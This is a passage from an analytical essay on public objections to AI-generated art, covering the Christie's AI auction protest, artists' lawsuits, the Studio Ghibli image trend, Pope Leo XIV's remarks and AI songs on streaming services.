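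The work's quality cannot explain this reaction, because people were thinking of something they already loved. The question also didn't mention artists losing work. But the word "discover" suggests that somebody hid the truth, so part of the disappointment may come from feeling deceived. People are also unreliable judges of how they would feel. With only 150 participants, the true figure could be from about 54% to 70%.

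When asked whether human and AI art differ in emotional value, 81% said yes. But most did not reject AI entirely. Only 31% said that people who use AI to make art should not count as artists. Another 42% would call them artists if they gave the AI significant guidance, and 13% would do so regardless. Most of these people would probably consider Paul Freeman of Calgary an artist.

Participants also said which kinds of art they would accept from AI. Digital art was among the most accepted, though only a little over a third chose it. Podcasts, television shows and films were the least accepted. This order does not follow the number of jobs at risk, since digital illustrators' losses are well documented and a podcast may employ only one or two people. Béchard and Kreiman suggest that people are more used to AI pictures, and that podcast listeners want to feel a connection with a personality.

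### Whether the backlash is a moral panic

In the sociologist Stanley Cohen's account of a moral panic, the media exaggerate a small incident, and public figures then condemn some group or practice as a threat to society's values. Experts offer remedies, and the authorities bring in rules that outlast the alarm. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that public anger at AI partly follows this pattern, though they accept that the social anxieties behind it are genuine and justified.

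They see one important difference from Cohen's account, which is that the loudest warnings about AI often come from the executives who sell it. They think a company that calls its product dangerous is also advertising its power, and that protesters who repeat the warning add to the advertising.

The Colorado dispute fits the start of Cohen's sequence well. A $300 prize at a state fair became international news, and strangers condemned the winner. The fair then brought in a disclosure rule that is still in force. Brewer and colleagues' experiment shows that one tweet expressing worry about AI art can change people's opinions without giving evidence of harm. But a tweet in favour of AI art changed opinions by about as much in the other direction, which looks more like ordinary persuasion than panic.

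The rest of the argument fits art less well. Companies usually sell image generators as a way for anyone to create, not as a danger to civilisation. The people raising the alarm often say they have been harmed themselves, whereas in Cohen's account those who condemn are mostly outsiders. Calgary's petitioners also made a specific request, that the library consult local artists before filling one post.

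A moral panic also has to be out of proportion to the harm. But a substantial minority of illustrators have probably lost some work to image generators, so critics did not imagine the harm. It is more plausible to accuse people of panic when they harass a hobbyist over a single picture, since that picture may not have lost anyone a commission.

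## The Christie's auction and the objection to training without permission

On February 7, 2025, the auction house Christie's announced *Augmented Intelligence*, an online sale in New York entirely of art that artists had made with AI. No major auction house had held such a sale before. The next day, an open letter appeared online asking Christie's to cancel the sale. Porterfield (2025), in *Thousands call on Christie's to cancel AI art auction in open letter*, counted 3,576 signatures by February 10. The total later reached 6,566, of which the letter's website had verified 5,720.

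The letter, *Cancel the Christie's AI Art Auction* (2025), is four paragraphs long. Its signatories alleged that many of the works were made with AI models trained on copyrighted art without a licence. They accused the models' developers of using artists' work "without permission or payment to build commercial AI products that compete with them". They did not argue that the works were ugly or that a machine cannot make art.

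The signatories included illustrators, art students, an architect and a deacon. One was Karla Ortiz, a San Francisco artist who is suing several companies that make image generators. In Michigan Public's *Christie's AI art auction inspires protests* (2025), Ortiz said that because Christie's is a household name, the sale "basically normalizes what I consider theft". Some of the Calgary petitioners may have felt the same about their library.

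### Which works the complaint covered

Ed Newton-Rex also signed. He runs Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies AI companies for how they obtain their data. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Artists Sign Open Letter Protesting Christie's Upcoming All-A.I. Art Auction*, he thought it likely that at least nine or so of the 34 works in the sale relied on models trained without permission. He did not blame the artists, and he suggested that Christie's withdraw only those works.

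The letter asked Christie's to cancel the whole sale, including works to which the complaint did not apply. Charles Csuri made *Bspline Men* in 1966 with a mathematical function, and Harold Cohen made a 1987 drawing with a program he had developed. ANU School of Cybernetics' *Wonder and Outrage at AI Art Auction* (2025) describes how Sougwen Chung recorded data from a brainwave headset and body movements and fed it to a painting robot. Refik Anadol used 1.2 million images from the International Space Station, all from public NASA collections.

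Other cases are harder to judge. Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst made their pictures with a model trained on altered images of Herndon. But an artist can add her own pictures to a general model that has already learned from millions of other people's, so using her own data does not always answer the complaint. Christie's said the artists had used AI in a controlled way with their own inputs, which does not settle whether they started from such a model.

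Nicole Sales Giles, the auction house's director of digital art, also defended the training itself. She said that AI learns from a whole set of images to create something new, and added, "That's influence. Not theft." Sarp Kerem Yavuz, whose work was in the sale, argued that most AI images combine millions of others, so no single artist can claim that one came from their picture. Yavuz's argument is a good answer to an artist who says that a generator copied a particular painting. But small uses of many artists' work can add up to a large one, so it is a weaker answer to the letter, which objected to developers using the paintings at all.

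Dryhurst pointed out that it is legal to use any model to make art. He resented that a debate about companies and state policy had turned against artists who were trying to come to terms with the technology. He and Newton-Rex largely agreed on that point.

### What the sale earned

Christie's went ahead with the auction and sold 28 of the 34 works for $728,784. Brady (2025), in *Christie's AI art auction outpaces expectations, bringing in more than $728,000*, compares this with an estimate of at least $600,000. HENI's *Refik Anadol Leads Christie's Online $728,800 'Augmented Intelligence' Auction* (2025) puts the low estimates at $806,100 in total and concludes that the sale fell short.

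The sale total includes buyers' fees, which the estimates exclude. The published prices are consistent with a 26% fee, which would put the winning bids at about $578,000 in total, slightly below the lower estimate. Anadol's work brought in $277,200, or 38% of the sale total, and the work with the highest estimate did not sell.

None of this shows whether the protest put buyers off. It may have discouraged some collectors while the publicity attracted others, and 37% of the registered bidders were new to Christie's.

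### The silent album

On February 25, while bidding was still open, more than 1,000 British musicians protested against the government's preferred opt-out system for AI training by releasing *Is This What We Want?*, an album of background noise from recording studios where nobody is playing. The titles of its 12 tracks spell out "The British Government must not legalise music theft to benefit AI companies". Newton-Rex organised the album, and the profits went to a charity for musicians.

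The credited musicians include Kate Bush, Annie Lennox and Hans Zimmer. Artists this famous are unlikely to lose their living to a music generator, so fear for their own jobs does not explain their objection well. They have a financial interest in consent, because a developer who needs permission may have to pay for it, and some record labels have since sold licences to companies that make music generators. But the album is a protest about jobs as well as permission, because its empty studios suggest a future in which musicians have no work.

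### Permission and jobs as separate complaints

A licence can satisfy the consent objection without saving anybody's job. Suppose a developer pays $100 million a year to train on a billion pictures, or ten cents a picture. Marek, the invented illustrator who lost $10,000 a year when clients turned to AI covers, has 500 pictures in the collection and receives $50 a year. If he agreed to the price, the developer has treated him fairly, but he is still $9,950 a year worse off than before his clients left.

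Adobe trained its generator, Firefly, on a restricted set of pictures to try to avoid the copyright dispute. But an illustrator can lose a commission to Firefly just as easily as to a generator trained without permission.

Artists can also object to training without consent when it costs them no work. If a developer copied Marek's covers to train a program that describes pictures to blind people, no publisher would use the program in his place, but he could still complain that nobody had asked him.

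A right to refuse might protect jobs indirectly if so many artists used it that developers could not build a good generator. But a single artist's refusal has little effect, and developers could still use old pictures whose copyright has expired.

### When an artist's own work becomes the competition

The two complaints reinforce each other when a generator competes with the people whose work it was trained on. A baker might not mind a visitor copying a recipe to use at home, but would mind if the visitor opened a shop next door.

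Image generators can compete with particular artists because users can request an artist's style by name. *Generative AI and Artists* (Wang, Bell and colleagues, 2023) examined about 1.5 million different prompts for Stable Diffusion. About 46% included an artist's name, and the most common was Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy painter. Someone who wants a dragon in Rutkowski's style can get one without paying him, from a model that may have learned the style from his paintings.

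An artist's style can also make a generated product more valuable. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, adding a named artist to the prompt raised what people would pay for a picture to hang at home by $4.67 on average, though the effect ranged from about $20 more to about $10 less across participants. In another experiment, the style of Alphonse Mucha added $7.52 to the value of a T-shirt, while Frida Kahlo's may have reduced it. Both painters are dead, but a living artist like Rutkowski could have to compete with people selling products in his style.

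Competition may also explain why artists began to object so strongly in 2022. Developers had trained earlier image-recognition programs on pictures copied from the web, mostly without asking, and artists protested far less. Those programs only labelled pictures. Many artists may not have known about the earlier copying, but the difference suggests that training without permission causes much more anger when the resulting program can replace the artist.

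### What people think after learning about training

Most people have no pictures in a training set. Ionela Bara, who studies how people perceive art, and colleagues tested whether learning about training changes people's opinion of AI art, in three experiments with 100 people each.

Bara writes in Scientific American that the first experiment used 40 images that DALL-E 3 had made in the style of the Spanish Impressionist Joaquín Sorolla. Half the participants saw the images without explanation. The others read a short text explaining that the model learns from many images of art and their descriptions, which can include the artist's name, and then produces new images from written prompts. Those who read the text found the images less morally acceptable, especially when somebody gained money or acclaim from them.

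The text did not mention jobs, so it gave people no new reason to fear for artists' work. It did not mention permission or payment either. Some readers probably inferred that nobody had asked the artists, but others may have been struck by how little work the person writing the prompt does. In a clearer test, one group would read that the artists had agreed and been paid, and another would read that nobody had asked them.

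Bara reports that the explanation did not make the images less attractive, but according to the abstract of *AI Contextual Information Shapes Moral and Aesthetic Judgements of AI-Generated Visual Art*, it did reduce their aesthetic appeal in contexts such as financial gain. The moral effect is therefore the more secure finding. The experiment had only about 50 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a small change in how much people liked the images.

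In the second experiment, participants read that some of the AI art had been praised, sold or exhibited. Knowing this did not make the art more acceptable to people who knew how the model worked. If the same is true outside the laboratory, a high price at Christie's would do little to reassure the auction's critics.

The third experiment tested for an automatic bias. Participants, who had not read the explanation, had to react quickly when a picture matched a pair of labels, such as "AI art" and "good". If they had an instinctive dislike of AI art, they should have linked it more readily with "bad" than with "good", but the researchers found no reliable sign of this.

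Bara concludes that people learn their moral resistance to AI art over time, but did not follow the participants over time. An average across 100 people could also hide an automatic reaction in the small group that moralises AI most strongly.

### The terms artists want

*Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 459 artists, recruited through social media, artists' groups and a commercial survey panel. Eighty per cent agreed that developers should have to disclose in detail which art they use to train AI models, and 62% agreed that these models threaten art workers. So at least 18% wanted disclosure without agreeing that the models were a threat to art workers.

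Artists can't refuse permission or send a bill if they don't know that a developer has used their work, but disclosing the use is not the same as getting their consent. The artists disagreed more about who should own an AI picture made recognisably in their style. Forty-one per cent said the artist whose style it was, 39% said the person who used the model and 27% said the model's developers. They judged each possible owner separately, so they could agree with more than one.

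When Lovato and colleagues asked artists what compensation would be fair, 37% of the answers were for some kind of payment and 51% were for none. The 51% was made up of 29% who set a condition on who profits, usually that no company should, and 22% who would donate their work for training or said they didn't need to profit. The researchers describe the whole 51% as artists who care about who profits from their work, but only the 29% chose an answer that says so.

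*When Algorithms Meet Artists* uses the answers of 252 American artists from this survey to examine whether public debate reflects their concerns. The researchers collected 131 articles, podcasts, legal filings and other documents from 2013 to 2025 and divided them into 891 passages, which software sorted into 22 topics. The researchers then turned the artists' answers into short statements and matched each to a topic.

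About 95% of the artists' statements fell into four topics. The topic that included ownership and transparency was seven times as prominent in the artists' statements as in the public passages. The ratio fell to 3.2 when the researchers compared the artists' statements with short opinions from the same public documents. For statements about whether AI is a threat, the ratio was only 1.35. This suggests that the public hears much more about AI threatening artists than about how developers obtain artists' work.

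But the ratios exaggerate the gap. The survey covered five themes, and the researchers made about five statements from each artist's answers. Two of the themes were ownership and transparency, so these would account for about 40% of the statements even if artists cared little about them. Artists also had no chance to talk about museums or the history of computer art, which fill many of the other topics. And some of the documents date from years before image generators reached the public, when artists had little training to object to.

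Artists' complaints about training appear to take up a small part of the debate, since the topic that includes them accounts for about 6% of the public passages.

### Whether buyers reward payment to artists

If buyers also object to training without permission, they should prefer AI pictures whose makers pay the artists. Wang and colleagues tested this in a conjoint study, which uses people's choices between products to estimate how much each feature matters to them. The 168 participants repeatedly chose between two AI-generated pictures or decided to buy neither. The pictures differed in price, material and what the artist received.

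People preferred pictures that earned the artist a share of each sale to pictures that earned the artist nothing. They also valued an assurance that the AI had not used any artist's style. Paying the artist a flat fee to let the AI learn their style may have made pictures slightly more appealing, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The flat fee most resembles a training licence, so licences alone may not win over buyers. A share of each sale helps an artist more when customers are switching to AI, because the payment grows with the generator's sales. Buyers may have been thinking about artists' livelihoods as much as permission, which none of the options mentioned.

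In the same study, 87% agreed that artists deserve fair compensation when AI uses their style. But respondents could agree without paying anything, and their choices between pictures were hypothetical too. The effect would probably be weaker at a real checkout, where a label about royalties might be in small print.

### The artists' lawsuits

Artists have asked American courts to decide whether developers needed their permission to train on their work. The main case is Andersen v. Stability AI, which began in January 2023 and was the first copyright class action against companies that make image generators. The *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026) names eight artists as plaintiffs, including the cartoonist Sarah Andersen, Karla Ortiz and Greg Rutkowski. They are suing Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway.

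In August 2024, Judge William Orrick allowed the main copyright claims to proceed. According to the law journal NYU JIPEL, he found it plausible that a trained model is itself an unlawful copy, but said this would depend on whether the model contains the artists' works in some form. AI companies generally argue that training is fair use, an exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. One factor courts consider in deciding fair use is whether the copying harms the market for the original. Artists therefore have a legal reason to stress competition, even if they are angrier about not being asked for permission.

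The court has not yet ruled on fair use in this case. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Judge Orrick postponed the next major hearing to September 29, 2027, at the artists' request and against Stability AI's wishes. He will then consider whether the eight artists can represent others and whether he can decide any of the claims without a trial. He has not set a trial date.

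Other cases are also unresolved. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney, and Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that a judge has ordered the studios to hand over some information about their own use of AI. Meta won dismissal of a 3D artist's proposed class action over training data, but the judge allowed the artist to revise it, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*.

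## The Studio Ghibli images and the fear that art loses its meaning

On March 25, 2025, a few weeks after the Christie's sale, OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT. Elton (2025) traces the trend that followed to Grant Slatton, an entrepreneur who used the generator to redraw a family photo in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company behind *Spirited Away* and *My Neighbor Totoro*. Within days, people had filled social media with Ghibli-style family photos, profile pictures and memes.

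The Decoder's *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week* reports that more than 130 million people made 700 million pictures with the tool in its first week. That total includes every style, so it doesn't show how many of the pictures imitated Ghibli.

OpenAI encouraged the trend. Its announcement featured a photo turned into anime, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, shared Ghibli-style images. According to Fortune (2025), the company had said the tool would refuse requests for the style of a living artist, but users could still ask for a studio's. Hayao Miyazaki, who co-founded Ghibli and directed many of its films, is alive and working, so the rule covered him, but users could get his style by naming the studio instead. Altman later suggested that artists might opt in and share the revenue when people requested their style.

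Some reactions were furious. The A.V. Club's *Studio Ghibli faces its biggest villain yet* accused OpenAI of stealing Miyazaki's style in the same week that his *Princess Mononoke* returned to cinemas. The White House added to the anger by posting a Ghibli-style picture of an immigration officer arresting a woman in shackles, which Design Observer's *Dispirited Away* (2025) treats as weaponizing the studio's warmth. The columnist Gearoid Reidy, however, welcomed the trend as a brief rest from social media's usual outrage.

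*Ghibli AI Trend Social Media Analysis* (2025), a study from Montclair State University, found about six negative posts mentioning "Ghibli AI" for every positive one, yet the most consistent emotion in the posts was joy. The ratio probably exaggerates the hostility, because people complaining about the trend had to name it, while those sharing pictures of their children had little reason to write "Ghibli AI".

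Studio Ghibli did not comment at the time. In October 2025, the Content Overseas Distribution Association, a Japanese anti-piracy group whose members include the studio, asked OpenAI to stop training on its members' work without permission. The immediate cause was Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator. The association argued that Japanese law generally requires permission in advance, so OpenAI could not simply wait for owners to object.

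A licence could resolve the objection about consent, but some people who disliked the Ghibli images feared that so many imitations would spoil the films.

### What Miyazaki called an insult to life

Many critics of the trend quoted Miyazaki. In 2016, years before the public had image generators, he used the phrase "insult to life itself" about a particular piece of animation. 404 Media's *Hayao Miyazaki, Who Said AI Is 'Insult to Life Itself'* instead says he "famously called artificial intelligence" by that phrase.

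*Hayao Miyazaki Calls AI CG Animation Presentation 'An Insult to Life Itself'* (Loveridge, 2016) describes the scene, which the Japanese broadcaster NHK aired in a documentary on November 13, 2016. Nobuo Kawakami, president of the technology company Dwango, and a team from its AI laboratory showed Miyazaki a computer-animated human figure. Their program had learned to move the body forward quickly without accounting for pain, and the figure dragged itself along by its head. The team thought such movements might suit zombies.

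Miyazaki answered by talking about a disabled friend whose muscles are so stiff that he struggles to do a high five. With that friend in mind, he could not find the animation interesting. "Whoever creates this stuff has no idea what pain is," he said, as translated in Fortune (2025). He objected to the team making entertainment out of a suffering body, not to copying an artist's style or training on drawings without permission.

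Miyazaki also had some objection to AI in general, and said he would never wish to use the technology in his own work. According to Epicstream, the team told him it eventually hoped to build a machine that could animate as people do, and might even replace them. IBTimes UK's *Legendary animator Hayao Miyazaki slams AI generated animation* quotes a broader remark from the same occasion: "We humans are losing faith in ourselves." He would probably dislike a film made by AI. His view of a family turning a holiday photo into a cartoon is much harder to guess, and The Decoder's *Studio Ghibli founder Hayao Miyazaki's viral AI criticism lacks crucial context* points out that he could consistently reject the first and accept the second.

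The quotation was already popular before the Ghibli trend. Fortune (2023) reports that people used it in February 2023 against Netflix Japan, which had generated the backgrounds of a three-minute film with AI and cited a shortage of animators. Artists accused Netflix of trying to avoid paying people. Two years later, critics used the quotation against images that borrowed Ghibli's style. Because it has been used for both complaints, repeating it shows that someone is angry about AI but is little indication of why.

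### Hoel's argument that copies drain the originals

The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel made the best-known case that the images damaged Ghibli's films in *Welcome to the semantic apocalypse*. He published it in The Intrinsic Perspective two days after the tool came out. Hoel writes that he exclaimed with delight when he turned a photo of his children reading into a Ghibli picture, but by the third picture "a creeping sadness set in".

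Hoel's explanation starts from semantic satiation, in which a word repeated many times begins to seem like an empty sound. Nobody knows exactly why this happens, but neurons may respond less to a repeated signal, so the word stops calling up its usual associations. Attention may also shift from the word's meaning to its letters and sounds. Hoel thinks imitation is a kind of repetition and can have the same effect on a whole culture. After enough Ghibli-style pictures, he suggests, people see the big eyes and pastel skies as a set of tricks, and the style no longer moves them when they see it in a film.

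Even poor copies can have this effect. Hoel compared a crowded scene that took a Ghibli artist 15 months with a version he generated in 30 seconds. He thought the generated crowd lacked the chaos and personality of the original, but it was close enough to remind people of it, and anyone could make thousands more.

This differs from the objection that AI pictures themselves lack effort or intention. Someone who thinks that can ignore them and watch *Totoro* instead. On Hoel's account, ignoring them does not help, because the pictures change how *Totoro* feels. The people who make them have fun, but everyone who loved the films loses something, including people who never wanted a generated picture. Each person making one can also truthfully say that one more family portrait does no harm.

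A second mechanism, which does not depend on tiredness, strengthens his argument. A style gathers meaning from where people see it. For forty years, Ghibli's look appeared mostly in and around slow, carefully made films, so a glimpse of it could bring back their mood. If it appears in advertisements, jokes about politicians and a picture of a shackled woman, it may bring those to mind too. Companies object for a similar reason when others put a famous brand name on unrelated goods, even if no customer is confused about who made them.

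### Reproduction before AI

People worried about copies long before image generators existed. The German critic Walter Benjamin wrote the classic account in his 1930s essay *The Work of Art in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction*. He argued that an original work has an "aura", which comes from its existing in one place and having its own history. A pilgrim who visits an altarpiece sees the same object that others have knelt before for centuries. A photograph of the altarpiece can go anywhere but lacks that history, and Benjamin thought the spread of photographs would make the aura wither.

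Benjamin saw gains as well as losses in the decline of aura. Aura had tied art to ritual and to the authority of whoever owned the object, and reproduction let ordinary people encounter art on their own terms. He also saw that some arts, such as photography and film, have no original in the old sense, so it makes little sense to ask which print or copy is the authentic one.

*Totoro* is a film, so on Benjamin's account it never had the aura of an altarpiece. Viewers love it even though they have only seen copies. Hoel must therefore fear losing something that survives exact copying, such as the feeling that this way of drawing belongs to a particular imagined world. Benjamin's essay is a precedent for worrying about technology and art, but he does not predict that imitations of a style will spoil a film.

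Scott Alexander, who ran the AI Art Turing Test, replied to Hoel within days in Astral Codex Ten's *The colors of her coat*. The title refers to ultramarine, a blue pigment that medieval Europeans made from a stone mined in Afghanistan. It cost so much that painters saved it for their most important subjects, above all the Virgin Mary's coat, and a peasant might see the color only in church. Chemists learned to make it cheaply in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth, the artist Yves Klein covered whole canvases in a synthetic ultramarine, and Alexander suspects he would frown and walk past them.

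He also gives the examples of gramophone records, which let people hear the tenor Enrico Caruso twenty times a day without going to Italy, and cameras, which made accurate views of Paris commonplace. In each case, people stopped marveling at something wonderful once it became easy to get. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation, and Alexander thinks it affects everything from coffee to freedom from cholera.

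Alexander says it would be facile to dismiss the present worry because people survived earlier ones. He accepts that he has lost something deep by being unable to marvel at Caruso, but he still cannot wish that nobody had invented the phonograph. He considers the comforting thought that easily produced art makes new forms possible, as mass-produced images and music did for Ghibli, but doubts that this will hold if AI becomes better than every artist at everything.

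He concludes that people can resist adaptation by paying attention. Someone who can no longer enjoy *Totoro* after seeing too many generated pictures has, in his phrase, a "skill issue". He limits this advice to individuals. A society cannot rely on a skill that many of its members lack, so he supports Hoel's search for a wider solution.

The two writers therefore disagree less than the exchange suggests. Both think that abundance can dull people's response to art. Alexander adds that this has happened many times and that each person has some control over it. His examples also make technology look slightly better than the Ghibli case does, because a Caruso record contained Caruso's own voice and ultramarine was not anyone's style. An AI-generated picture in the Ghibli style is neither Miyazaki's work nor a new artist's.

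### Which premises evidence could test

Hoel's argument depends on several psychological claims. Seeing many imitations must weaken people's response to the original more than seeing the original itself many times would. The effect must also last, and it must spread beyond one style to support his fear for "the entire human artistic endeavor". No experiment can settle whether such a loss would outweigh the pleasure that millions of people took in their pictures, because that is a question of value.

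The comparison with semantic satiation gives limited support to the fear that art loses its meaning. A word recovers its meaning soon after a person stops repeating it, so if images worked the same way, *Totoro* would feel flat only briefly. Since Robert Zajonc's experiments in the 1960s, psychologists have also repeatedly found that people come to prefer things they have seen before, though the effect can reverse when they see them too often.

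Hoel's own family is a small counterexample. His son chooses *Totoro* every weekend and the children know its scenes by heart, yet they had not tired of it, and neither had Hoel, who says he loves it too. He could reply that a repeated film still has its story, whereas the imitations repeat only the surface. That distinction is reasonable, but it means that repetition alone does not cause the loss of meaning.

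Hoel says many people report a change in how they relate to art. These people chose to write about the trend, and some of their reports contradict the fear that art loses its meaning. One reader who replied on The Intrinsic Perspective had come to admire real artists far more. That fits the finding that people rate human-made pictures higher when they can compare them with AI-made ones.

In their label experiment, Malecki and colleagues also tested whether seeing a picture labelled as AI-made changes people's views of AI and of careers in art.

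| Average agreement, from 1 to 7 | Saw an "AI" picture | Saw a "human" picture | Saw no picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI threatens jobs and well-being | 4.59 | 4.50 | 4.55 |
| AI threatens human identity | 3.73 | 3.75 | 3.78 |
| AI can count as an artist | 2.66 | 2.49 | 2.36 |
| Art is a career worth pursuing | 5.63 | 5.89 | 5.47 |

The only clear gap in the table is in the last row, where people who saw a "human" picture thought better of art careers than people who saw none. The researchers had not predicted this, so the result needs to be replicated. AI had made all the pictures, so believing that the artist was human was enough to produce the gain. There is no sign that "AI" pictures put people off art careers, since those who saw one were, if anything, slightly more positive than those who saw none.

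These results count against the idea that a glimpse of AI art makes people despair of human artists. They are much weaker evidence about Hoel's fear, because each participant saw one picture, once, and nobody then looked at a human original to see whether it had lost anything. The study was also too small to reliably detect very slight effects, which could matter if people see such pictures every day.

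A proper test would begin with people who have never seen *Totoro*. For two weeks, one group would see twenty Ghibli-style AI pictures a day, another would see twenty real frames a day from other Ghibli films, and a third would see neither. Everyone would then watch *Totoro* and say how much it moved them. If Hoel is right, it should move the first group least. If it moved the second group just as little, the cause would be familiarity with the style, and Ghibli's own posters and toys could have the same effect. Showing everyone another Ghibli film three months later would test whether the effect lasts.

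### Pope Leo XIV and an artist's reply

Pope Leo XIV took up the question of what machine-made art lacks in his message of January 24, 2026, *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*. He warned that AI could dismantle much of the creative industry and turn people into "passive consumers of unthought thoughts". He added that companies were reducing masterpieces to "mere training grounds for machines". He did not say whether the loss of jobs, the loss of meaning or the use of art for training troubled him most.

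Pope Leo's first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, followed in May. Harris (2026) describes its warnings about AI and disinformation and its discussion of the power of Picasso's *Guernica*. On October 2, Leo spoke to artists and curators at the Vatican. Lee (2026), in *Pope Leo Calls to Save Art From AI*, reports that several had worked on the Vatican's pavilion at the Venice Biennale, a major international art exhibition.

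In that address, *To the Artists participating in the Meeting promoted by the Dicastery* (2026), he claimed "an ontological difference — even before an aesthetic one" between art and what a machine generates from other people's images. An ontological difference is a difference in what something is, regardless of how it looks. If Leo is right, better generators cannot remove that difference, and it does not matter that people often cannot tell the two kinds of picture apart. A writer in the Catholic magazine Commonweal had earlier made a similar point, saying that an algorithm's work "risks nothing, loses nothing".

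Leo's view conflicts in one respect with Hoel's. If a human work has a spark because of what it is, no number of imitations can remove it, and *Totoro* is as valuable as ever. But Leo also warned the artists about sameness and "the noise that makes it impossible to listen". A work could keep its value while people lost the ability to notice it, and Hoel's complaint would then still hold.

Sarp Kerem Yavuz, one of the artists in the Christie's sale, answered later that month in *An open letter to Pope Leo XIV in defence of AI-generated art* (Yavuz, 2026). He accuses Leo of a false choice between human artists and artists who use AI. He says artists have always used tools, including troubling ones. The photographer Richard Mosse took portraits of fighters in eastern Congo on infrared film that the American military had developed to detect camouflage, and the film turned the green landscape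 pink. Jon Rafman made a body of work entirely from Google Street View screenshots. The cameras on Google's cars had no artistic purpose, so Yavuz thinks Rafman's work would also be lacking by Leo's reasoning.

Yavuz grants that AI can produce pictures without purpose or craft and can substitute for skill. But he replies that a digital camera in automatic mode can do the same, and that in both cases the person decides how much to control the tool.

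Yavuz's Rafman example is good because it shows that a person can make art by choosing among pictures that a machine took for other reasons. But it does not answer all of Leo's claim, because Leo was speaking of machines that work from "millions of images created by others", and Street View records streets. Yavuz also goes too far when he calls the Church's position anti-AI. In January, Leo had written that the task was to guide digital innovation, not to stop it, and had spoken of AI tools as possible allies. Leo has not said clearly whether an artist who spends weeks directing a generator is making art or only receiving what a machine makes, a question that Paul Freeman's residency in Calgary raises.

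### If every artist kept a job

If a government guaranteed every illustrator and animator their present income for life, and OpenAI paid Studio Ghibli for a licence on terms the studio liked, the job threat and the studio's complaint about consent would both disappear.

Hoel's complaint would still stand under the licence. He wrote about watching a film with his children, and his sadness did not depend on anyone losing work. The licence might even make things worse for him, since a studio paid for each picture would have a reason to encourage more of them. The remedy would be fewer imitations, which neither wages nor royalties would bring about.

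Leo's ontological claim would also survive, though his warning about the creative industry would be much weaker. Miyazaki's original complaint would survive too, because a well-paid animator can still make something cruel. The artists might also want more than a salary. Someone who spends 15 months on one scene presumably hopes that people will look at it closely, which a guaranteed income would not ensure.

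Some objections to AI art have nothing to do with employment, but it is much less clear how many of the people who complained about the Ghibli pictures share them. If their main complaint was that the art was losing its meaning, fans of the films should have been angrier than people who had never seen one, and AI pictures in no recognisable style should have caused far less anger. If those pictures caused just as much, their main complaint was something else.

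## AI songs on streaming services and in the charts

People who shared Ghibli-style pictures knew that AI had drawn them, but The Velvet Sundown, a folk-rock band that appeared on Spotify in June 2025, had a profile naming human members who did not exist, including "vocalist and mellotron sorcerer Gabe Farrow". The Fader's *The Velvet Sundown’s AI saga is 2025’s weirdest music story* (2025) describes how the band released two albums that month and soon had a million monthly listeners.

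Berklee's *The Velvet Sundown* reports that Reddit users grew suspicious when the band's songs kept appearing in Discover Weekly, a playlist Spotify compiles for each listener. In July 2025, after a hoaxer had posed as the band's spokesman, its makers admitted using AI. The Star's *'We're AI,' popular indie rock band Velvet Sundown admits* (2025) quotes a new profile that called the group an "ongoing artistic provocation".

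Radio X reports that the audience grew from about 300,000 to 1.3 million monthly listeners while the story was in the news. But Spotify's monthly count includes anyone who plays a single song, so many of the new listeners may only have been curious. The admission and the publicity also came at the same time, so it is impossible to tell whether the admission itself attracted people or put them off.

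Some later acts were open about using AI. Telisha Jones, a poet in Mississippi, turns her words into R&B songs with the music generator Suno and releases them as Xania Monet. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that Monet has appeared on the Billboard charts and signed a multimillion-dollar record deal. A song by Breaking Rust, an AI country act with an anonymous creator, topped Billboard's chart of country downloads. Mixmag Asia counted more than three million Spotify streams for the song in under a month.

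A song can rank high in a download chart with very few sales. 101.5 The Fox's *AI Singer “Eddie Dalton” Has 11 Singles On iTunes Top 100* reports that Eddie Dalton, an AI blues singer created by the South Carolina producer Dallas Little, held 11 of the 100 places with fewer than 7,000 sales in total, an average of under 640 per song.

In April 2026, "Celebrate Me" by IngaRose, another invented R&B singer, reached number one on iTunes. In *iTunes Gamed Again with Another AI Singer at Number 1*, Friedman (2026) wrote that IngaRose was "quite possibly" Little's work too, but did not establish it. According to the singer's Instagram page, a person wrote the lyrics and the arrangement was "refined using Suno". A fan could have taken this to mean that musicians had recorded the song and AI had only polished it. Friedman was unimpressed by the disclosure and called the singer "totally fake".

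Deception can explain much of the anger at The Velvet Sundown, but less of the anger at acts that admitted using AI. Some listeners also resent hearing AI songs they did not choose. In *The pushback against AI songs is music to my ears*, the columnist Dave Lee (2026) calls finding them in a playlist a "deeply violating experience".

### How a streaming service divides its money

Musicians also worry that AI songs take money from them. Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay royalties from a shared pool, in proportion to streams. If an artist's songs get 1% of all streams, whoever owns the rights to them gets 1% of the pool. The pool depends mainly on subscriptions and advertising, so it does not grow when subscribers listen more. A subscriber who starts playing an hour of AI music every night therefore reduces every human artist's share, even if she plays their songs as often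 as before.

The French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days, according to its spokesman Wendel (2026) in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. But these tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025.

Streaming fraudsters upload songs, use bots to play them and collect the royalties. AI generators make this easier because they can produce enough songs to spread the plays thinly. Ten million plays of one unknown song would look suspicious, but a thousand plays each of 10,000 songs might not. Fraudsters therefore have a reason to upload songs even if nobody wants to hear them.

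Suppose a service has a monthly pool of €1 million and 100 million streams, of which 3% are of AI songs. If 85% of those 3 million AI streams are fraudulent and the service removes them, 450,000 remain alongside 97 million streams of human-made songs. AI songs then receive about 0.46% of the pool. The table compares this with other cases, ignoring fraudulent streams of human-made songs.

| Case | Human-made songs receive | AI songs receive |
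|---|---|---|
| Money followed uploads, half of them AI | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| AI has 3% of streams, and the service pays for all of them | €970,000 | €30,000 |
| AI has 3% of streams, and the service removes the fraud | €995,400 | €4,600 |
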